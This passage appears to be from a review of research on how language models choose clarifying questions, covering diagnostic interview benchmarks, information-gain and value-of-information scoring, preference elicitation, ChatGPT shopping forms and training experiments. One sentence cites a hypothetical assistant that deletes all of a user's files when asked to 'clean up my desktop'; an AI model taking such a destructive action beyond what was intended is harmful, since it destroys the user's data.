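Even the best questioner earned little more than half of the available credit. GPT-5.4 took twice as many turns as Gemini 3.8 Flash to reach similar accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B kept a reasonable list of disorders but asked poor questions about them, and its interviews usually came close to the 20-turn limit. Qwen3 235B tended to settle on a diagnosis before it had enough evidence.

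Most of the models dropped disorders that the evidence hadn't yet ruled out. Among the interviews that ended in a correct diagnosis, those with a more complete list of possible disorders in the first three turns finished sooner. Easier patients could explain some of this correlation.

The question score measures how well a question separates the disorders the model is considering, so a question that separates two wrong diagnoses still counts as useful. The score correlated moderately (0.46) with two psychiatrists' ratings of the questions.

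A model's apparent efficiency also depends partly on the patient simulator. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played the same patients, GPT-5.4's interviews averaged 10.6 turns instead of 15.1.

### More history without better diagnoses

Some clinics could use a language model to take a patient's history before the appointment. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on this task, using 520 simulated patients across 26 diseases. The models asked multiple-choice questions. They were scored on how many of the facts they gathered matched the diagnostic guideline for the patient's disease, and on whether GPT-4o-mini could name the disease after reading the finished interview.

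After five questions, GPT-4.1 had gathered 4.8 matching facts on average, and its interviews led to the right diagnosis 74.6% of the time. Human clinicians, using the same format, gathered 4.4 and reached 68.2%. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model on diagnosis, gathered 3.9 and reached 58.1%.

The scoring and the test setup make the comparison with clinicians less impressive. If a question offers five symptoms and the patient picks one, the scoring records the other four as absent, and each can earn a point. Long lists of options therefore raise the score. GPT-4o-mini also made every diagnosis, so the clinicians couldn't use the information they gathered.

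Models allowed up to nine questions gathered more history, but their diagnoses did not become steadily more accurate. A model could ask several questions about a symptom only loosely connected to the disease, and these could match the guideline without helping to identify the disease. Qwen2.5 models gathered more matching facts in Korean, where they asked about a wide range of symptoms, but got more diagnoses right in English, where they pursued one symptom at length. Counting relevant facts therefore does not show how well a question separates the possible diseases. The order in which a model obtains the facts may also matter, as it appeared to in MT-InfoSeek.

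### Dangerous but unlikely diagnoses

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness without timely treatment. One imagined interviewer asks about a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, and identifies the disease. The other assumes a migraine or tension headache and asks only about stress, screens, water intake and family history.

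MTDiag is a dataset and a set of proposed scores, and the paper reports no results for any model. The dataset combines 1.3 million synthetic cases, records of about 68,000 emergency patients and 415 case reports, many about rare diseases. The scores would flag a model that asks only about one wrong diagnosis, or that stops before asking about enough of the right disease's symptoms. They would also weight errors by the harm they cause, such as a dangerous delay in treatment.

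Information gain doesn't measure harm. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for tension headache, 37% for migraine and 3% for giant cell arteritis. If asked "Does light bother you?", 80% of people with migraine and 20% of the others say yes. If asked "Does your jaw hurt when you chew?", half of those with arteritis and 2% of the others say yes. With these invented figures, the question about light yields 0.26 bits and the question about chewing only 0.05.

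A program that ranks questions by information gain would ask about light, which mostly separates two conditions that are rarely dangerous. But a "yes" to the chewing question would raise the chance of arteritis from 3% to 44%, enough to justify urgent care. Scoring questions by their value for the decision, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do, could put the chewing question first because missing a case is so harmful.

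MedClarify's equal weighting would make this problem worse. A "yes" about chewing leaves all three diagnoses plausible, so uncertainty rises. Giving that answer half the weight in the average gives the question a gain of −0.17 bits. The part of the score that rewards different kinds of disease might make up for this, as might the question that looks for conditions outside the list. Wong and colleagues did not test whether MedClarify's questions were safe or what effects asking them would have.

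A test's choice of cases can also hide this weakness. The pre-consultation study left out diseases that are very rare or that need an examination or scan to diagnose. MTDiag's case reports fill some of that gap, but they are freely available online, so models may have been trained on them. MTDiag's symptom score also gives the most credit for asking about symptoms that nearly everyone with the disease has, even if people with other diseases have them too, and less for asking about a rarer symptom that points to one disease.

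### Patients who answer too neatly

MedClarify's simulated patients give clear answers, one fact at a time. Real patients may be unsure, contradict themselves, or mention something important that nobody asked about. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too favourable. Unclear answers make a question less informative, as with the misreported USB test. A program that assumes clear answers will therefore overrate questions that patients find hard to understand.

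A patient who volunteers information could help direct prompting more than it helps question scoring. If the man with chest pain mentions at the start that he has been drinking heavily, the model may not need a well-chosen question to think of pancreatitis. Simulators that reveal only what the doctor asks for make questioning look more important than it would be with such a patient.

Newer simulators are designed to give more natural answers. DIPSY gives each patient a life story and describes symptoms without clinical terms, and three clinical psychologists rated its conversations as realistic. MTDiag uses a model trained to write like ordinary chatbot users, whose messages are often vague or incomplete. But both fix the true facts in advance, so neither can show how a model handles a patient who misremembers. Long interviews cause another problem. *Format Inertia* found that, in a working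 medical service, models trained mostly on short interviews began to repeat themselves in longer ones.

### Trials with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, with patients who came to a primary care practice with urgent concerns. AMIE took their histories by text chat and suggested possible diagnoses. Its lists of diagnoses and plans for care were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, although it had no access to the patients' medical records. Its diagnoses also often matched those that later tests established.

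This study provides better evidence than any simulation that a model can usefully interview real people. It provides little evidence about how the model should choose its questions, because it did not compare AMIE with a version that chose them differently. The study was also small and preliminary, and the researchers call for larger comparative trials.

Randomised trials have also tested medical chatbots, including one for primary care (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*). In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients at several hospitals used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, used it with help from staff, or did not use it. The main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and how easily patients and doctors communicated.

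Those outcomes matter to hospitals, but they can improve even if the chatbot asks ordinary questions, because the specialist starts with a written history. The trial also excluded people with psychological disorders, the patients that DIPSY simulates. To find out whether scored questions help real patients, researchers would need to randomise patients between two versions of the same system that differ only in how they choose questions.

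## Everyday assistants: what to ask and whether to ask

A textbook can list the diseases that cause chest pain, but no list covers everything a person might want from "Give me some gift ideas." Without a list of possibilities, a program can't work out how much a question would narrow them down. An everyday assistant can also do the task without asking a question.

### Grouping answers by meaning

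A system without a list of possible intentions behind a request can look at possible answers instead. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gives each request to five different language models, whose answers should agree if the request is clear and differ if it is vague. A program groups the answers by meaning, treats the share of answers in each group as a probability, and calculates the entropy.

Suppose that two of the five answers to the gift request suggest gadgets, two suggest concert tickets and one suggests toys. The entropy is 1.52 bits. A language model proposes the questions "Who is the gift for?" and "When do you need it?", then answers both in the user's role. The gift is for a ten-year-old niece, and her birthday is in two weeks. The five models then answer the request again with one of these replies added. If four of them suggest toys when told about the niece, the entropy falls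 to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.80. If adding the date doesn't change the groups, the gain is zero, and CLAIM chooses the question about the recipient.

CLAIM scores each of its three candidate questions using a single simulated reply. The score therefore measures the gain from that one reply rather than the expected gain across possible replies, so a poor question can score well by chance.

Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of vagueness. If all five models take "football" to mean soccer, the entropy is zero, even though many users mean American football. Five good soup recipes may differ a lot, but a user who asked for any soup recipe doesn't need a clarifying question. Yang and colleagues recognise both problems and have another model judge whether the request lacks essential information. If that judgement conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides. The entropy test appears very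 sensitive. Its threshold is 0.45, and one dissenting answer out of five gives 0.50 with natural logarithms, so only unanimous answers would count as clear.

Scoring three questions this way takes 20 full answers, as well as the questions, replies and judgements. The researchers therefore scored questions only in advance, to produce about 10,000 training examples. They used these to train a model with 8 billion parameters that needs one call per request. To test whether the choice of question mattered, they trained a second version on examples whose questions they had not selected by entropy reduction. Another language model then judged how often each version asked about the right missing fact. The table also includes a model four times the size without this training.

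| Test set | Trained on questions selected by entropy reduction | Trained on questions selected without it | Untrained Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test (synthetic requests) | 55.2% | 43.1% | 54.4% |
| IN3 (vague instructions for tasks) | 71.6% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| CLAMBER (general requests) | 62.3% | 45.0% | 56.4% |

Selecting by entropy reduction made a clear difference on all three sets. But the larger untrained model came close to the small trained one on the first set, so some of what the small model learned may be an ability that larger models already have.

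Deciding whether to ask remained hard for CLAIM. After further training with reinforcement learning, it decided correctly on 82% of the synthetic requests but only 65% of those in CLAMBER. Experts and ordinary users also compared its replies with those of other models. Against most models, they preferred CLAIM's replies more often than not, with more ties against the stronger ones. None of these evaluations measured whether the user's answer to the question would have led to a better result.

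### Questions that help an agent finish a task

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measured results directly using τ-Bench. In this test, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by looking up records and changing orders or bookings. They made the customers' opening requests vague and added a second, smaller model, the clarifier. Each time the agent uses a tool, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

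They trained the clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, by rewarding questions whose answers made the customer's true goal more probable. If $g$ is a written statement of the goal, $L$ its length in tokens, $x$ the conversation so far, and $q$ and $a$ the question and answer, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(g \mid x, q, a) - \log P(g \mid x)\right].$$

This is Kriz and colleagues' realised reward divided by the length of the goal. A reward of 0.15, the average after 200 training steps, means that the answer made each token of the goal about 16% more probable. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing, and it can be negative if the model asks an unnecessary question, because an irrelevant answer can make the goal harder to predict.

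The simulated customer used in training revealed information only when asked a specific, relevant question. A more forthcoming customer might have explained everything in reply to "Can you tell me more?", and the clarifier could then have earned high rewards without learning to ask useful questions.

The researchers trained on shop conversations and tested on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the success rates with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

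| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer, with nothing subtracted | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the increase in the goal's probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer states the full request at the start | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

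Telling the agent everything at the start (bottom row) raised its average success across the two domains only from 15.4% to 18.0%, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information. The trained clarifier achieved nearly all of that gain, reaching 17.8%.

Training on ratings of question quality worked as well on the shop tasks but did much worse on the airline tasks. This fits the view that a question can look good without being informative, although a difference of four percentage points on the airline tasks is only two tasks.

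The lower scores in the fourth row are puzzling, because subtracting $\log P(g \mid x)$ should barely change which questions the training favours. Training compares several questions proposed at the same point in a conversation, and this term is the same for all of them. The lower scores may come from a difference in how the researchers scored silence, or from chance differences between training runs.

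Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. With Qwen3-8B, a larger model without this training, the clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success fell slightly to 23.0%. The 3.7-point gain from the trained clarifier weights the 50 airline tasks as a group equally with the 115 shop tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points. When the agent was DeepSeek-V3.2, the untrained Qwen3-8B improved success about as much as the trained clarifier (39.6% against 39.7%), but it asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7.

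Deng and colleagues also varied how many questions the clarifier could ask. Success rose from about 15% to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

### A full bit that isn't worth asking for

Both methods favor questions that reduce uncertainty, but some uncertainty has no effect on what the assistant should do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a train to a meeting in another city. The meeting starts at ten or eleven, with equal probability, so asking which would gain one bit of information. But the fast train arrives at 9:15 and the next one at 12:40, so the assistant should book the fast train either way.

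The value of information, a measure from decision theory, takes this into account. It compares the result the assistant can expect if it decides after the answer with the result it can expect if it decides now. The assistant should ask only if the difference is greater than the cost of asking. With $U(d)$ for the expected worth of action $d$ under the present belief, $U(d \mid a)$ for its expected worth after answer $a$, and $c$ for the cost, the net value of a question is

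$$\mathrm{Net}(q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\max_d U(d \mid a) \;-\; \max_d U(d) \;-\; c.$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the user wants to bring a bicycle. The fast train doesn't take bicycles, but a slow one that leaves at five in the morning does. Say that the fast train is worth 10 points to a user without a bicycle and nothing to a user with one, and that the slow train is worth 6 to either. If the assistant decides now, it should book the fast train, for an expected 9 points. If it asks about the bicycle first, it can expect $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$. With a cost of 0.2 points per question, the two questions compare as follows:

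| Question | Expected information gain | Worth of deciding now | Worth of deciding after the answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the meeting start at ten or eleven?" | 1 bit | 9 | 9 | −0.2 |
| "Are you bringing a bicycle?" | 0.47 bits | 9 | 9.6 | +0.4 |

Only the less informative question is worth asking. Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. If the trip mattered a tenth as much, every worth in the table would be a tenth as large. The bicycle question would then be worth 0.06 before the deduction for asking, and the assistant should book the fast train without asking. Its confidence that the fast train is right would be 90% in both cases, so a rule based only on confidence would treat them alike.

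### Testing the rule against simpler ones

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with four simpler ones: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the language model decide, and asking until the model states a high enough confidence. Under the value-of-information rule, the model proposes questions, estimates how likely each answer is, and states its belief again after each imagined answer. A program does the rest of the calculation.

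They used three kinds of task, all with simulated users. In the guessing task, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. The combined score adds ten animal games to one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. In the flight task, the model saw which flights a traveller had chosen in five earlier rounds and had to predict the next choice. In the shopping task, it had to buy a product after the researchers had removed details such as the colour and size from the request. These are GPT-4.1's scores after subtracting 0.01 or 0.05 for each question, with the best setting shown for the two rules that need tuning:

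| Rule | Guessing, cost 0.01 | Guessing, cost 0.05 | Flights, cost 0.01 | Flights, cost 0.05 | Shopping, cost 0.01 | Shopping, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Model decides | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fixed number | 14.40 | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
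| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The rule performed best or close to best in every setting without tuning. The best fixed number of questions varied with the task and the penalty for asking, and an assistant wouldn't know it in advance. Letting the model decide worked badly in the guessing task, where it asked 17.8 questions per animal. Asking twenty questions per animal did slightly better than the rule when the penalty was low, and never asking worked best in the shopping task when the penalty was higher.

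The rule also didn't always stop asking when it should have. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing task, it beat the best tuned alternative when the penalty for asking was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. At 0.10, it scored 1.38, while a confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing.

Two examples show how the value-of-information rule responds to stakes. In an animal guessing game, an assistant using the rule stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca. With a 90% confidence threshold, it made the same guess after seventeen questions. In a diagnosis, the assistant using the threshold stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. With the value-of-information rule, it kept asking and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

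The animal game also shows a weakness in looking only one question ahead. With 100 equally likely animals, an even split raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so the exact one-step value of the question is 0.01. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05, so the rule should have ended the game before asking anything. It continued only because the method estimated the value of the first question, "Is the animal a mammal?", at 0.26. The model's probability estimates before and after the imagined answers were evidently inconsistent. The diagnosis task didn't have this problem, because doubling a 1-in-15 chance of a 10-point reward is worth 0.67, well above the penalty. The method's estimate there was 0.6.

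Dong and colleagues' method, which they describe as free of parameters, still requires someone to decide how much a right answer is worth and how much to penalize each question. In these tests, the researchers set both values. An assistant that books trains would have to estimate them for each user, and a wrong estimate could make it ask too many or too few questions, as a badly chosen threshold would.

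### Finding out what people like

Recommendations add a further difficulty because users may not know what they want until they see a choice. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced GATE in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In GATE, a language model interviews the user before doing the task, and it may ask open questions or invent borderline cases for the user to judge. The researchers tested it with people on recommending articles, making moral judgements and deciding which email addresses are valid. The interviews were often more informative than instructions participants wrote or examples they labelled, and participants said the interviews took less effort.

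GATE uses direct prompting, so its results show that a model's unscored questions can be better than none. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) presents OPEN, a system that adds scoring. A language model first names the features that might matter, such as a hotel's price, noise and distance from the centre. A separate program keeps many guesses about how much weight the user gives each feature, and raises or lowers each guess's probability according to how well it predicts the user's answers. The program chooses the comparison that should be most informative, and the language model puts it into ordinary words.

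Suppose that half of the guesses put price first and half put quiet first. Asking "Would you rather have a cheap room on a busy road or a quiet one at twice the price?" would help show which half is right. The answer to "Would you like a lower price if everything else were the same?" would be yes under every guess, so it wouldn't help choose between them. In tests with people, OPEN did better than existing methods that used only a language model or only experimental design.

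Handa and colleagues point out that the weights also show how much each feature matters to a recommendation, and that updating them takes far less computation than running a large language model. But the program adds up the features separately, so it can't represent a traveller who cares about noise on work trips but not on holiday unless the language model makes that combination a separate feature.

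Later studies haven't settled how much scoring questions helps real people with their own preferences. BED-LLM's film test scored the questions but used simulated users. CollabLLM's trial involved real people, but it tested a way of training the model rather than question scoring.

### What questions cost people

The costs of 0.01 and 0.05 in Dong's tests are invented, but survey researchers have measured how people react to being asked for more. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 people in a web survey to chatbots that asked them to elaborate on their answers and sorted those answers into categories during the interview. Asking people to elaborate produced more detailed and informative answers but made their experience slightly worse.

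That result isn't a direct measure of how much an assistant's questions bother its users. Someone booking a trip gets a better booking by answering more fully, while a survey respondent gains nothing personally. The traveller may mind a useful question less than the respondent would, but may mind a useless one more if it delays the booking.

The chatbots in the experiment were also slightly too likely to assign people to categories that didn't fit, which Barari and colleagues attribute to respondents' tendency to agree. This tendency makes a yes-or-no question less informative, as wrong reports did with the laptop's USB test. An assistant can avoid some of this loss by asking "Which of these do you need?" instead of "You need the larger one, right?"

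Questions can also intrude on privacy, which a penalty per question doesn't capture. Dong and colleagues note that reducing uncertainty can mean asking for sensitive facts, such as medical symptoms, and that users should be free to decline. A question about a health condition may take as long to answer as one about a favourite colour, but most people would find it more intrusive.

### How ChatGPT asks

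OpenAI's public guidance resembles a value-of-information calculation without the numbers. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. In that case, a question would be a minor inconvenience compared with the possible loss.

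OpenAI has described its assistant's questions in most detail for shopping. *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) presents a tool that asks about the buyer's budget, who the item is for and which features matter, then spends several minutes preparing a guide. Users can also mark products as "Not interested" or "More like this", which lets them reveal preferences they might struggle to describe. For simple requests, such as checking a price, OpenAI recommends an ordinary reply. It trained the underlying model, a version of GPT-5 mini, by reinforcement learning on shopping tasks. The announcement doesn't describe any step that scores possible questions against each other, and the accuracy it reports is the share of recommended products that met the user's requirements.

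By late 2026, such questions may have become routine. For *The Form Before the Answer* (2026), Ptacek collected 7,313 ChatGPT answers to 765 buying prompts from Germany, the UK and the US on 20 and 21 October. A follow-up form came with 79.4% of the answers and had 4.4 questions on average, almost all of them multiple choice. Budget came up in 87.1% of the forms and brand in 0.4%. Forms for washing machines usually included questions about household size, and those for pain relief about age and symptoms.

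Ptacek runs Rankscale, which sells brands a service that tracks these forms, and the prompts were the company's own rather than a sample of what users ask. OpenAI's documents neither confirm nor contradict the figures. The *ChatGPT release notes* for that October announce interactive elements in answers but don't mention follow-up forms. OpenAI's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, advises users to include their budget, preferences and requirements themselves.

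If the figures are right, the forms ask several questions at once, unlike most of the experiments, so a later question can't depend on an earlier answer. Spreading the questions over several turns usually worked better in Huang and colleagues' tests, but a person may find one short form less tiresome than four exchanges.

ChatGPT also suggests answers in the forms. It had already answered every question in 86.5% of them, and it had selected the middle price range in about nine in ten budget questions. In all 24 UK forms about running shoes, it assumed that the buyer would run on roads and pavements. Pre-filling is a compromise between asking and guessing. Users can at least see the assumptions, and those whose needs match the suggestions can accept them all with one click.

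But an unchanged answer is weak evidence of what a buyer wants. Suppose the preselected middle price range suits half of all buyers, and half of the others don't bother to correct it. Three-quarters of the forms will then show the middle range, which is wrong for a third of the buyers who submitted them. An assistant that treats the selection as a stated preference will confidently recommend products at the wrong price to that third.

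## Training experiments: teaching models to choose questions themselves

A program that scores questions has to repeat its calculation every time an answer changes the belief. Amortisation moves this calculation into training, where a program scores the model's questions and the model learns to ask the better ones more often. After training, the model asks questions without the scoring program. The idea comes from experimental design. Kriz and colleagues trace it to Deep Adaptive Design, a 2021 method that trains a neural network to choose the next experiment directly from the results so far.

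Users can adapt a scoring program to a new task by giving it a new list of targets. But a trained model can rely only on what it learned, so it may ask poor questions when a conversation differs too much from those in training.

### Learning from better and worse questions

Mazzaccara and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small model could learn from its own scored questions. Llama 2 7B was given eight objects and proposed questions, predicting the answer for each object, until one question split the objects four and four. A program then paired each evenly splitting question with the proposed questions that gained less than 0.8 bits of information, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on 55,000 such pairs.

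On new objects from familiar categories, training raised the success rate from 56.7% to 68.9% and shortened successful games from 7.1 questions to 5.2. On celebrities, games shortened by about as much, but success barely changed (71.1% to 72.2%). The clearest improvement came when the first answer was a "no" that ruled out one of the two categories on the list. The untrained model often followed with an uninformative question, while the trained one asked about the remaining category. Training the model to imitate only questions that split the list evenly, with no worse questions for contrast, lowered its success rate on all three sets of eight-object games.

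Ordinary requests don't come with a list of eight objects, so *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used an ideal reply instead. One language model played a user whose personality and tastes were hidden from Mistral 7B, the model being trained. GPT-4, which could see them, wrote the reply that would suit the user best. Mistral 7B then held ten short conversations with the simulated user about each request. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained model's replies won 72% of comparisons with the original model's.

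Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own replies. When they used GPT-4's ideal replies instead, the model began to make things up, presumably because those replies contained facts about the user that hadn't come up in the conversation.

### A reward from the model's own beliefs

Both of these methods train on questions collected beforehand, whereas reinforcement learning scores new questions as the model improves. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model continues the same game in eight different ways, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

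The score had two parts. One was the expected information gain of the next question, calculated as in BED-LLM from the model's own list of targets and predicted answers. The other gave 5 points for naming the target within three questions and took away 1 point for each of the other questions. The researchers used only the second part for the first half of training, because the model rarely made a specific guess at the start.

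They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as fruit, sports and rivers, then tested them on animals and plants:

| Model and category | Untrained | Trained | BED-LLM, same untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The trained models took no longer than the untrained ones, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. The smaller model gained far more from training than the larger one, which was already much better at guessing animals.

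In one game, the target was a honey bee. The untrained 14B model learned early that the animal lived on land, lived in groups, and ate plants. It then asked about deer, pigs, sheep, rodents, horses, elephants and camels, and it was still naming mammals when its 20 questions ran out. The trained model started with "Is the animal a mammal?" and won in 11 questions.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reward for information gain. The 7B model also made specific guesses more often after training, and it can't win without making one. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the two rewards to future work. Kriz and colleagues provide some evidence by training a different small model, Gemma 4 E4B, with the information-gain reward alone. When that model asked questions without reasoning first, it did no better than before training.

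### A fixed list of 200 animals

A reward based on the model's own beliefs has the same weakness as BED-LLM with a small model. If the platypus is never among the model's candidate answers, the model gets no reward for a question that would identify it. The way questions are scored also changes during training, because each update changes the model's beliefs as well as its questions.

Kriz and colleagues avoided both problems by taking the beliefs from outside the model. They fixed a list of 200 equally likely animals and used GPT-5 as the answer model, asking it how likely "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each animal and question. GPT-5 also played 250 games, which supplied 1,200 unfinished conversations as starting points. From each one, Gemma wrote out some reasoning and then a question. With $h$ for the conversation so far, the reward for question $q$ was

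$$R(q) = \sum_t p(t \mid h) \sum_a p(a \mid t)\,\log \frac{p(a \mid t)}{p(a \mid h)}.$$

The logarithm is the realised reward for one animal and one answer, and the sums average it into the expected information gain.

Suppose 40 animals are still equally likely and every answer is certain. An attempt that ends with a question splitting the animals evenly gets a reward of 1 bit, and one that ends with "Is it a zebra?" gets 0.17. If the eight attempts average 0.6 bits, training makes the even-split attempt more likely, including the reasoning that led to its question, and the zebra attempt less likely.

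The contents of the list affect these rewards. It has 12 tiger entries, two of which, the Siberian and the Amur tiger, are the same animal. It also lists both "honey bee" and "honeybee". Because tigers make up 12 of the 200 entries, "Is it a tiger?" has an expected gain of about 0.33 bits at the start of a game. With only one tiger on the list, the expected gain would be about 0.05 bits.

### What the animal training changed

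Before training, letting Gemma reason lowered its success rate in all four categories tested (animals, plants, celebrities and countries). The average information gain of its questions improved only for countries. In the city game, by contrast, reasoning helped Qwen3-8B a great deal. The token limit may explain part of Gemma's drop, because the model had to fit its reasoning and its question into 1,024 tokens, and a game that ended without a valid question counted as a loss. Training, which allowed only 512 tokens, may have taught Gemma to finish its reasoning in time as well as to ask better questions.

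After training, the reasoning model had the highest success rate in all four categories, including 43.3% on new animals and 40.7% on plants. The new animals were never targets in training, but they were on the list of 200, so training still rewarded questions that separate them. The plant result is therefore better evidence of a general improvement. Training Gemma to ask without reasoning improved its results on animals, celebrities and countries but worsened them on plants.

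BED-LLM did only slightly better than the untrained reasoning model, and in some categories it did worse than the untrained model without reasoning. It also took about 40 minutes (2,376 seconds) per game, 61 times as long as the trained model's 39 seconds. The ratio depends heavily on the software, though. Choudhury and colleagues' own version took about 90 seconds per game with a much larger model.

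Training took 250 steps of about 47 seconds each, or 3.3 hours, which is about as long as five BED-LLM games. An assistant that plays the same game thousands of times would quickly make up that time. The comparison leaves out the cost of GPT-5's answers and any difference in hardware.

The researchers also trained a version on realised gain. It won 34.0% of the animal games, compared with 43.3% for the version trained on expected gain, and its questions averaged about 0.42 bits instead of 0.48. Expected gain should be the steadier signal because luck doesn't affect it. But the realised version did better on celebrities (23.3% against 17.3%), and each figure comes from one trained model playing 150 games, so both differences could be chance. Because only 100 of the 200 animals served as training targets, the realised version also got a small extra reward for questions whose answers differed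 between those 100 and the full list.

### Training a model to look ahead

Rewarding a model for immediate gain trains it to choose questions greedily. Kriz and colleagues instead trained a model to look ahead by adding the discounted gain of later questions to the reward for the first. They tested this on an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. Only eight of the tests are informative in any one case, and one further test shows which eight. Like the question about the router's settings page, that test reveals nothing about the disease but makes the next question much more useful.

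When the reward covered two steps, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, learned to start with a test that was less useful immediately but led to better diagnosis later. After one test, a program using the results could name the disease in 3.1% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the model trained on immediate gain. After five tests, it could do so in 75.0% of cases, compared with 30.2%. In Twenty Questions, the two-step reward added less than 0.02 bits per question, because a player who can ask about any feature of an animal has much less need to plan ahead.

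### Copying a program that knows the rules

The rewards above score a model's question but don't give it an example of a better one. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) instead trains a model to copy a program that asks good questions. The tasks come from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that a fixed program can score without a human or language model as judge.

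- In Circuit Decoding, three hidden circuits each turn three binary inputs into one output. The player can ask for 18 of the 24 possible outputs, then has to give all 24. The number of logic gates is known, which rules out many combinations.
- In Movie Recommendation, a simulated user gives hidden weights to eight attributes of a film, such as pace or realism. The player asks the user to choose between two films ten times, then recommends one of 40 others.
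- In Word Guess, the player looks for one of 40 five-letter words. After each guess, coloured tiles show which letters are right and which are in the wrong place.

Because these tasks have exact rules, the teaching program needs no language model to predict answers. It keeps a probability for every possible solution in the circuit and word tasks, and approximate probabilities for the values of the eight weights in the film task. It always chooses the question with the highest expected gain. Li and colleagues ran it on several thousand new puzzles of each kind, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each task. One version learned only the program's questions and final answers, while another also learned to write down the program's probabilities before each question.

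| Task | Measure | Untrained | Taught the questions only | Taught the questions and beliefs | Teaching program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Decoding | All three circuits right | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Movie Recommendation | Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Word Guess | Average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The film measure is strict, since recommending the second-best of 40 films counts as a failure. Recommendations from the model that wrote its beliefs ranked about fifth on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranked about seventh in the original benchmark. The same trained model got 97.4% of individual circuits right, and Gemini got 39.8%. Gemini is an older model that had no training on these puzzles and received different prompts, so the comparison mainly shows how much training on one task can improve a small model.

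### Why copying the questions sometimes fell short

The film task was hard for the model that learned only the questions, but its questions weren't the main problem. The researchers separated asking from answering by swapping each in turn:

| Who asked the ten questions | Who chose the film | Best film recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Trained model | 8.5% |
| Teaching program | Trained model | 8.5% |
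| Trained model | Near-exact calculation | 30.5% |
| Teaching program | Near-exact calculation | 47.3% |

Better questions made no difference when the model chose the film, but they raised success by 17 points when a program made full use of the answers. The pattern was similar in Battleship.

To choose a film, the model must infer eight weights from ten comparisons and then apply them to 40 films. A model trained only on questions and final recommendations has seen no examples of these steps. The other version writes out the weights and a score for every film, then recommends the highest-scoring film. In Circuit Decoding, the outputs the model requests already make up most of the final answer, so writing out the belief added almost nothing.

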